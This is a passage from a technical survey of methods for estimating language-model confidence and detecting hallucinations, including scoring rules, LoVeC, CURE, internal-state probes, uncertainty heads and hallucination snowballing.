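which is lowest at q = 0.7. The table compares it with two other penalties, the absolute difference between confidence and truth and the logarithmic penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be the case):

| Stated confidence | Brier | Absolute difference | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
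| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.39 |

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the expected Brier and logarithmic penalties are both lowest when the model states a confidence of 0.70. The expected absolute difference keeps falling as the stated confidence rises, so training on it would teach the model to overstate its confidence. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence in a false claim approaches 1.

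A proper scoring rule cannot supply information the model lacks. If nothing in the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, the best it can do is give every claim a confidence of 0.7, the average accuracy, which doesn't help rank them.

### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

LoVeC (ACL, July 2026) trains a model to end each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For the training data, the model writes answers about subjects people have asked chatbots about, and GPT-4o checks each sentence against search results and rates it from 0 to 10.

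The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce its own answers with these ratings attached as confidence scores. This mainly teaches the model the format. The second stage uses one of two methods.

With *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several scored answers to the same prompt. A frozen copy of the original model checks the sentences against evidence, and each answer earns a reward:

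reward = λ × (1/n) × Σ_i [ 1 + ( f_i × log c_i + (1 − f_i) × log(1 − c_i) ) / R_max ]

Here n is the number of sentences, f_i is the rating of sentence i, and c_i is its stated confidence. Both f_i and c_i are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constants λ and R_max set the scale. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The code also adds a small bonus for accuracy and a penalty for missing scores.

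*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers with identical sentences. The preferred answer, y_w, carries GPT-4o's ratings, and the other, y_l, carries random wrong scores. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β × log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from the model after the first stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the two models close. The loss falls as the correct scores become more likely relative to the random ones.

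The training data covered about 80% of the 7,919 subjects in a collection called WildHallu. The tests used held-out WildHallu subjects, PopQA and biographies of 183 people. The table shows how well different methods scored the same biographies, written by the original Llama 3:

| Method | Brier | ECE | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| P(True) after fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.40 |
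| Number stated afterwards | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| LUQ (resampling) | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, supervised training only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

Training greatly improved both calibration and ranking compared with asking an untrained model. Compared with LUQ, nearly all the gain was in calibration. LUQ had no labelled examples to learn the right scale from, so a simple adjustment of its scores might close much of the calibration gap.

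LoVeC did not make the answers noticeably more accurate. On WildHallu, average factuality was 0.72 for the original model, 0.73 with GRPO and 0.74 with DPO, and the answers stayed about the same length. The trained models still make about as many errors, but they give more of them low confidence scores.

The scores are also not probabilities. GPT-4o gives a partly correct sentence a middling score, so a 5 can mean that half the sentence is wrong rather than that the whole sentence has an even chance of being true.

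In one of the paper's examples, an answer about the *Daubert* ruling on expert evidence in US courts gives a score of 8 to the false statement that the ruling moved the evaluation of this evidence to a panel of scientific advisers. It later gives a score of 10 to a correct statement that the trial judge is the gatekeeper.

The researchers also compared reward formulas for GRPO. On WildHallu, the ECE was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a squared one and 0.108 with one based on the absolute difference. They credit the logarithmic reward's success partly to its being a proper scoring rule. The squared reward is also a proper scoring rule, so the logarithmic reward's heavier penalty for confident errors is a more likely reason it did better than the squared one.

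### CURE: scoring claims before writing the answer

*Think Through Uncertainty*, by Liu and Wang, presents CURE, a method that assigns confidence to claims instead of sentences. The model first reasons about the question and notes what it is unsure of. It then lists separate claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1, and a final prompt turns the list into an answer. The answer can leave out claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

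Training Llama 3.1 8B takes three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples. VeriScore, the fact-checking system mentioned earlier, checks the claims, and a larger model corrects the confidence scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. DPO compares two versions of the same list of claims, one with the model's original confidence and one with corrected confidence. The corrected version is the preferred one.
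3. GRPO rewards factual accuracy. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so that this stage does not directly train the confidence scores.

The reward in the third stage is

reward = Σ_k (z_k − 0.6)

where z_k is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false. Each true claim adds 0.4 and each false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. An answer that breaks the rules from the first stage gets −1 instead.

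The tests used biographies and two sets of more varied questions, FactBench and LongFact. The first four columns of figures below are for biographies:

| Training so far | True claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AUROC on FactBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores from token probabilities) | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 | 0.541 |
| Format examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.395 | 0.620 | 0.563 |
| Rewards for relevance and format | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 | 0.605 |
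| Corrected confidence (DPO) | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 | 0.648 |
| Reward for accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 | 0.667 |

Unlike LoVeC, CURE made the answers much more accurate. L2RF, which also uses reinforcement learning to improve accuracy but doesn't train confidence, reached 47.1% on biographies, 77.1% on FactBench and 79.4% on LongFact. CURE reached 65.9%, 84.4% and 90.2%.

CURE's confidence scores had the best AUROC on FactBench and LongFact, but on biographies the original model's token probabilities were better on all three measures. LitCab, a small trained correction to the token probabilities, also beat CURE on all three, with an AUROC of 0.693. Liu and Wang explain that the original model made many errors on biographies and gave most claims low confidence. This could account for its good ECE and Brier score, but not for its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how high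 or low the scores are overall. However, each model was scored on its own claims, and CURE may have left out the errors that were easiest to spot.

The second stage uses preferences instead of a scoring rule. On FactBench, it improved ranking but not calibration. AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, while the ECE stayed at about 0.16 and the Brier score worsened slightly from 0.200 to 0.214.

Liu and Wang also tried a single GRPO reward that combined accuracy with the Brier score. About 95% of the confidence scores then rose above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so high confidence was nearly always rewarded. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, and differences in how many claims were true affected the reward much more than differences in how well the confidence scores matched the claims' accuracy. DPO avoids the problem of comparing different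 claims because the two versions of an answer it compares contain the same ones.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also trains accuracy and confidence separately, and reports better calibration for whole answers with equal or better accuracy. For individual claims, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead combines the claim scores into one score for the response, by multiplying them or taking the lowest, and trains that score. This avoids labeling every claim, but when a response is wrong, the model gets no direct signal about which claim deserved the low score.

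### What a trained model learns about its own accuracy

A model could learn to predict its errors by learning which subjects it tends to get wrong or by learning to detect when its answers would vary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated these two methods by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

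Multiple choice makes both quantities easy to compute. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency measures how far it concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

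Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, an added layer read a confidence score from the network, and this score correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics kept out of the training data. But on science and medical topics, the scores followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The scores were far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option.

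Arithmetic gave the opposite result, probably because the test questions were much closer to the training questions. The same model's scores correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the scores followed consistency again. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the score was to consistency.

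The models in this study chose from given options and wrote no text, so the result may not carry over to long answers. If it does, a trained model's confidence in a claim about an unfamiliar subject would contain much the same information as resampling. It would be low when the model's answers would vary, but high for an error that the model would repeat every time, such as the claim that Vermaas studied in Utrecht. Training with a proper scoring rule would not prevent this, because the models in this study were also trained to minimise a squared error.

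Some results from LoVeC are consistent with this. When trained on WildHallu and tested on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 from resampling. A similar method trained on TriviaQA reached 0.86, although it also had far more training examples. However, averaging LoVeC's scores with LUQ's improved the ranking of sentences in long answers. This suggests that the two signals differ, but it isn't conclusive, because averaging two noisy measures of the same thing can also help.

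A developer can use long answers to test whether training a model to score its confidence teaches it to detect errors it repeats. The developer collects claims that recur in every resampled answer, on subjects outside the training data, and labels each one true or false. If the trained model's confidence scores are no lower for the false claims than for the true ones, the training has not taught it to detect these errors.

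## Reading confidence from the model's internal states

A model's stated confidence score is itself generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. A program with access to the model's internal states can instead read the numbers the model computes while generating the answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether a word, phrase or claim is false.

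### Hidden states and attention maps

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. In the first layers, these numbers mainly reflect the token itself. Later layers add information from the preceding text, so the hidden state of "Utrecht" in the Vermaas biography can also reflect that the sentence is about a botanist's education. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state at the last layer.

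Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, but weighted sums of them can. One weighted sum might be high whenever the text is about a place, and another whenever it is in French. The simplest probes are weighted sums chosen to be high when the text is false.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several *attention heads*. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. At "Utrecht", one head might put 0.7 on "studied" and 0.2 on "at", while another puts nearly all its weight on "Vermaas". An *attention map* is the full table of one head's weights. Mistral 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so every answer has 1,024 maps.

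A model computes internal states for any text it reads, whoever wrote it. A probe on one model can therefore score another model's answers, which is useful when the other model's internal states aren't accessible.

### The first probes

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) put its accuracy at 60% to 80% in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. SAPLMA gives each statement a single score, so it cannot locate an error within a sentence. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) note in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* that SAPLMA's training statements were synthetic, and that a model's own errors may differ from them.

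*Semantic entropy probes*, by Kossen and colleagues (2024), trains probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across resampled answers, from the hidden states of a single answer. This avoids the resampling but is somewhat less accurate. Because the probes predict disagreement between answers rather than falsehood, even a perfect probe would, like resampling, miss errors that the model repeats from one answer to the next.

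### From labelled answers to a score

Later probes learn from errors in the model's own long answers. A developer can build one in five steps:

1. Have the model write long answers on many subjects, and set some subjects aside for testing.
2. Mark the spans of text that state facts, and label each span true or false.
3. Run the answers through the model and save the hidden states or attention weights at every token.
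4. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the saved numbers.
5. Combine the token scores into one score for each span or claim.

The simplest classifier is linear:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns w·h_i + b into a probability that the token belongs to a false span, and confidence is one minus this probability. For example, if hidden states had only three numbers, a token with h = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5 would have a probability of σ(0.7), or 0.67, of belonging to a false span.

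The way a program combines the token scores can greatly change the result. Suppose the tokens of "joined the national herbarium in 1894" score 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.65. Their average is 0.15, which gives the claim a confidence of 0.85. Using the highest score instead gives a confidence of 0.35. The highest score is better at catching one wrong detail, but a long claim is more likely to contain a stray high score.

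Vazhentsev and colleagues let training decide how much each token counts. Their method, INTRA, computes a weighted average of the hidden states, with weights

α_i = exp(θ · h_i) / Σ_k exp(θ · h_k)

where θ is another learned list of numbers. A linear classifier then scores the claim at each middle layer, and a regression combines the layers' scores.

### Probes for names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity has an exact position in the text, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it, without first splitting the answer into claims.

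The researchers collected answers to LongFact and to a new set of questions ten times as large, which adds biographies, court cases and requests for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Entities that Claude could not verify counted as false. An entity also had to be right in its context, so "Utrecht University" would count as false in the Vermaas biography even though the university exists.

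Labelled spans are often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has one part for tokens and one for spans:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ_i w_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i∈s} p_i)

The label y is 1 for false items and 0 for true items and tokens outside any entity. BCE is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, which is −log p for a false item and −log(1 − p) for a true one. The weight w_i (a single number here) is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities.

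Suppose the probe gives "Utrecht" 0.80 and "University" 0.10. The token part adds penalties of 0.22 and 2.30 before weighting, so it pushes the probe to raise its score for "University", even though that word isn't wrong. The span part uses only the highest score, so its penalty is 0.22. This means a false span needs only one high-scoring token to keep the span penalty low, while a true span needs all its tokens to score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the weight from the token part to the span part. The probe therefore learns from every token at first and later concentrates on the most informative one.

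A linear probe does not change the model. The researchers also trained probes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe. Training can reshape the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but this also changes what the model writes. A penalty on the difference between the old and new token probabilities limits the change. With a strong penalty, Llama 3.1 8B's outputs stayed almost the same and the probe's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.894 for the standard LoRA probe and 0.854 for the linear probe.

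The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers (LongFact), medical questions (HealthBench), short trivia answers (TriviaQA) and maths problems (MATH). The training data contained no HealthBench questions or maths problems.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
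| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes far outperform the other methods on long answers, but the comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy. For each entity, the program cut the answer off just before the entity and sampled ten continuations. These can differ because the model turns to another topic, not because it is uncertain about the entity.

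On LongFact, the LoRA probe detected 72% of false entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. In an answer with 20 true entities and five false ones, that would mean about 3.6 correct warnings and two wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

The maths result is surprising for a probe that learned only from entities, and the researchers take it as a sign that the probe detects a more general signal of correctness. Solution length may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Each solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher, and harder problems probably need longer solutions.

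#### What transfers and what does not

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but Obeso and colleagues found that they are a poor substitute for long answers as training data. When tested on long answers, linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they had. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short answers.

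Probes transferred better between models, and scoring another model's answers typically changed the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Probes on larger models did best, and every probe found errors more easily in the answers of smaller models.

Token probabilities can mislead when one model scores another's text, as they did in the test by Yeh and colleagues. A probe may avoid this problem because it learns from labelled examples which features of a text are associated with errors.

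#### False relations between real things

Some errors don't involve a false entity. Suppose the biography claimed that Vermaas got her post at the herbarium because of her moss catalogue, when she wrote the catalogue years later. The post and the catalogue are both real, but the causal link between them is false. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, so the training data include some false relations, but the researchers list errors of this kind as a main limitation.

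An entity probe also needs an extra step to score claims, such as matching each claim to its words and taking the highest score among them. This should work for "She joined the national herbarium in 1894", but the claim that Vermaas was a botanist has no date, place or number for the probe to score.

### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov and colleagues score whole claims, using attention maps instead of hidden states. Their *uncertainty head* is a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model, with about 10 million parameters.

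For each token it receives two groups of numbers:

F(t_i) = { α^{q,l}(t_i, t_{i−j}) for j = 1 … k } together with { log P(v) for the m most probable tokens v }

The first group contains the attention weights from token t_i to each of the k tokens before it, for every head q and layer l. The best k was between 2 and 5. With k = 2, Mistral 7B has 2,048 of these weights per token. The second group describes the model's token probabilities at that position.

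The head first compresses these numbers and adds a marker to the tokens that belong to the claim. It then processes the entire answer, averages the results over the marked tokens and outputs the probability that the claim is false. Because the head reads the whole answer, it can use the context that a claim loses when a splitter extracts it. But it depends on matching each claim accurately to its words in the answer.

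For training, GPT-4o split biographies by the model into claims and labelled each claim. The table shows the PR-AUC for finding false claims by Mistral 7B, with training on biographies only:

| Subject | Chance | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
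| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The scores are lower outside biographies, but so is the score expected by chance, because Mistral made fewer errors on those subjects. Relative to chance, the result for films is better than the one for biographies. Adding training data from the other subjects hardly helped.

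A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English biographies, also worked in other languages. Its PR-AUC was 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31 for CCP.

To find out which inputs matter, the researchers trained the same head on different sets of inputs and tested it on further biographies. Attention weights and token probabilities together gave a PR-AUC of 0.64, and hidden states alone gave 0.58. Adding hidden states to the other two lowered the score to 0.59. With hidden states, the head began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, learning the particular examples instead of a general pattern. With attention weights, it could sometimes train for more than ten passes without overfitting. This is probably because hidden states contain much more about the subject of the text.

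### Newer probes

Two papers from 2026 try to find the boundaries of false statements without a separate splitter. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes on Gemma 3 12B. One marks where the answer makes a checkable claim, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. On validation data, with claim boundaries supplied by a larger model, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In live use, it relied on the first probe's boundaries and read a version of Gemma that further training had changed. 85% of its warnings were then correct, but it found only 56% of the false claims. An AUROC measured on claims whose boundaries are already marked can therefore overstate how well the complete system works.

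The same study has evidence that internal states contain more information than a model can put into words. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 attempts to correct or withdraw each false claim. Using probes to choose the best attempt succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade the attempts from 1 to 10.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) labels each token as the beginning of a false span, the continuation of one, or neither. Beginnings are hard to find because they are rare, making up about 2.4% of tokens in answers by the small model SmolLM2. The paper's most complex classifier was right for 54% of the tokens it marked as beginnings, but found only 23% of the actual beginnings. Its PR-AUC was 0.36, slightly below the 0.37 of an earlier method that uses attention.

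They also found, more usefully, that another model's hidden states can work as well for this task as those of the model that wrote the answer, or better, even when the other model is smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects hallucinations in document-based answers without access to the model that wrote the answers. But each probe works only with the model, layer and numerical precision it was trained on, so changing the observing model means training a new probe.

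### New subjects and new tasks

A probe can do well on new subjects and still fail on a new kind of text. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Output | Same dataset | Other datasets, mixed tasks | Other tasks only |
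|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | Short | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | Short | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the whole output | Short | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | Long | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty head | Long | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Probability of the whole output | Long | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short outputs, the output's probability, a score that needs no training, beat both probes on data unlike their training data. No method worked well on such data when the outputs were long.

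Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Shelmanov and colleagues, whose head transferred from biographies to films and cities. An account of a film's history resembles a biography, and the same model labelled both. The long outputs in the new study were mostly news summaries and answers to biomedical questions, and each had one score for the whole text. Its probes also had only 1,800 training examples. The grading method mattered too. After training on other datasets, SAPLMA kept 42% of its same-dataset performance on long outputs when a language model graded them, compared with 9% under the standard automatic measure. A probe therefore needs testing on the kind of text it will score in use, even if it has already passed a test on new subjects.

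The two studies also differ on the best input. Stacey and colleagues found that attention weights and hidden states from middle layers did about equally well on related data, but the hidden states held up better on a new task. Hidden states from the last layers held up worst. The probes of Obeso and colleagues read a layer 95% of the way up the network, so they may also do poorly on new tasks. They did well on new prompts asking medical questions, but the answers were still long factual texts labelled by the same procedure.

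Vazhentsev and colleagues tested methods on the harder task of judging single claims without the answers they came from. They trained most methods on claims about people, places and films, and tested them on nine datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA had the best average AUROC, at 0.78. Asking the model for a score reached 0.75, SAPLMA and CCP each reached 0.70, and the uncertainty head reached 0.63. The head did best on claims from long answers, which it was designed for, and fell behind on other claims. Much of its input is missing when a claim appears alone.

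### What a probe detects

Suppose a probe gives low confidence to the false claim that Vermaas studied at Utrecht. The claim may conflict with something the model learned. The model may also have been unsure which university to name, or may simply have learned little about Vermaas. In ordinary answers these conditions tend to occur together, so a high AUROC doesn't reveal which one the probe detects. The table shows cases in which they would lead to different confidence scores:

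| Claim | If the probe detects falsehood | If it detects uncertainty | If it detects unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but the same in every resampled answer, about a famous person | Low | High | High |
| True, but different in other resampled answers, about a famous person | High | Low | High |
| True and the same in every resampled answer, about an obscure person | High | High | Low |

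A probe can't check a claim against the world, so it can detect a falsehood only as a conflict with what the model has learned. This is possible in principle, since earlier research cited by Vazhentsev and colleagues found that a model may encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one.

The trivia test by Obeso and colleagues is some evidence that probes detect more than uncertainty. It included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 and the LoRA probe had 0.98, so the probe must have caught many wrong answers that varied too little for resampling to detect. However, the probe was trained on other questions from the same collection, so it may have learned which kinds of questions Llama gets wrong.

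There is also evidence that internal signals reflect familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets the signals it studies as measures of how familiar an entity is, not of truth, and cites a study that reached a similar conclusion about the recall of knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' labels may even teach a probe to detect obscurity, because true facts were labeled false if Claude could not verify them online.

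Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided their test claims into five groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and INTRA significantly outperformed the other methods in every group. A probe that measured only the subject's fame would be of little use within a group, because the subjects there are similarly famous.

A probe can also learn some other property that accompanies truth in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, and they strongly tracked other properties, such as whether the model was following instructions or how likely its response was.

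More data of the same sort cannot fix this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the model always gives the answer its instructions call for. If that answer is always true, "true" and "as instructed" are the same label, and a probe cannot distinguish them. *Grounding Probes* similarly points out that when the same labelling rules are used for both the training and test data, a good result may show only that the probe has learned the rules.

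A single scale from false to true may also be too simple. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 open models and found a third internal signal, distinct from those for true and false. If this signal covers claims about which a model has learned nothing, a probe with only two labels has to classify those claims as true or false.

A developer can test a finished probe by holding the subject constant, then the model's uncertainty. Within-answer AUROC holds the subject constant because it compares only claims from the same answer. If it is near 0.5 while the pooled AUROC is high, the probe has probably learned only which subjects are difficult. To hold uncertainty constant, the developer can repeat the previous section's test on claims that recur in every resampled answer. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on those claims would mean that the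 probe detects some errors that resampling cannot.

Testing whether a probe tracks truth rather than likelihood requires pairs of sentences that differ in one fact, where the model assigns the false version a higher probability. In an earlier example, a model gave "Utrecht" a probability of 0.50 and "Amsterdam", the true answer, 0.30. A probe that tracks likelihood would score the Utrecht sentence higher, while one that tracks truth would score the Amsterdam sentence higher. If a probe scores the true version higher in most of several hundred such pairs, on subjects outside its training data, likelihood cannot explain its performance.

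## How earlier errors in an answer affect confidence in later claims

A model's probabilities for each claim depend on the text it has already written, so an early error can make a later claim look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model writes that Ada Corwin, an invented American geologist, "was born in Tulsa, Oklahoma", when she was born in Denver. The model gave "Tulsa" a probability of 0.40 and then, with "Tulsa" already in the text, gave "Oklahoma" 0.98. A splitter turns the sentence into a claim about the city and a claim about the state. Both are false, but the claim about the state has a much higher token probability.

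The 0.98 is the model's confidence in Oklahoma if Tulsa is right. Its confidence in the claim itself also has to allow for the 60% chance that Tulsa is wrong. Suppose that in that case the probability that Corwin came from Oklahoma is only 0.05. The overall probability is then

P(Oklahoma) = P(Oklahoma | Tulsa) × P(Tulsa) + P(Oklahoma | not Tulsa) × P(not Tulsa)

= 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.42

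The token probability of 0.98 is correct for the next word given the text so far, but it is more than double the probability that Corwin came from Oklahoma, which is what a reader wants to know. A system that warns about claims below 0.7 would flag the city but not the state.

CCP has the same problem, because its formula depends on the same preceding text. Resampling can avoid it, because the model generates the birthplace again in each new answer, and about 42% of new answers would place Corwin's birth in Oklahoma. This works only if the new answers don't repeat the original error.

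### Snowballing

A model can also invent new facts to fit an earlier error. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this *hallucination snowballing* in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes–no questions:

- Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? (It always was.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (None did.)
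- Does a series of flights connect these two cities, given a list of 12 flights? (It never did.)

A model that gets one of these questions wrong can support its answer only with a false claim, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and whenever that answer was wrong, they then justified it. The researchers then asked the same model about the supporting claim in a new session. GPT-4, for example, first wrote that 9,677 equals 13 × 745, but in the new session it answered that 13 is not a factor.

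| Task | Wrong answers (ChatGPT / GPT-4) | False supporting claims the model later rejected (ChatGPT / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% / 75% | 37% / 93% |
| Senators | 31% / 87% | 69% / 74% |
| Flights | 82% / 88% | 97% / 94% |
| Average | 60% / 83% | 67% / 87% |

(The paper's count for ChatGPT's senators, 98 of 153, would give 64% instead of 69%.)

The models could therefore reject most of the false claims they had just made. This is useful for confidence scoring because checking a claim separately from the answer can catch errors that look plausible within it. However, the study reports rejection rates only for false claims. Confidence scoring also requires knowing how often the model would reject true ones.

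The researchers chose questions likely to cause snowballing. Each takes several steps to work out, but the models committed to an answer in the first word. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. In the answers that remained wrong, errors still built on each other. GPT-4 made 58 such errors, and in 55 of them it rejected its own false claim when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

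### Newer models and reasoning

Many current models reason before they answer, so they no longer have to commit to "yes" or "no" in the first word. This removes the main cause of the errors in the 2023 tests, but later parts of an answer still depend on earlier ones.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in ordinary factual prose. Open models from three families wrote long answers, and Claude labelled the claims with the help of web search. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false if the claim before it was false. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of claims that followed a true claim were false, and the rate was 1.08 times as high, or about 80%, after a false claim. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 29% after a true claim and 1.71 times as high, or about 50%, after a false one.

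Errors can also cluster because one part of an answer, such as a list of awards, is harder than the rest, so the ratio doesn't prove that one error caused the next. To test causation, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the model generating the answer and adjusted the generating model's token probabilities wherever the two diverged sharply. This reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The adjustment kept the average gap between the two models constant, to rule out a simple transfer of knowledge. But it still used the stronger model's probabilities for the candidate words, so that model's knowledge may explain some of the improvement.

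The paper's title refers to how much reliability declines within an answer, relative to its starting level. On one set of questions, the share of false claims rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end for the largest Qwen3 model, and from 63% to 72% for the smallest. The largest model's accuracy fell more but remained far higher throughout.

In runs of false claims, the model's entropy rose at the first false claim and then fell by half within a single token, while the gap between its probabilities and the stronger model's took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. Scores based on the model's own uncertainty therefore gave weaker warnings about most of the errors in these runs. The comparison leaves out true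 claims, so it doesn't show how much the AUROC would fall.

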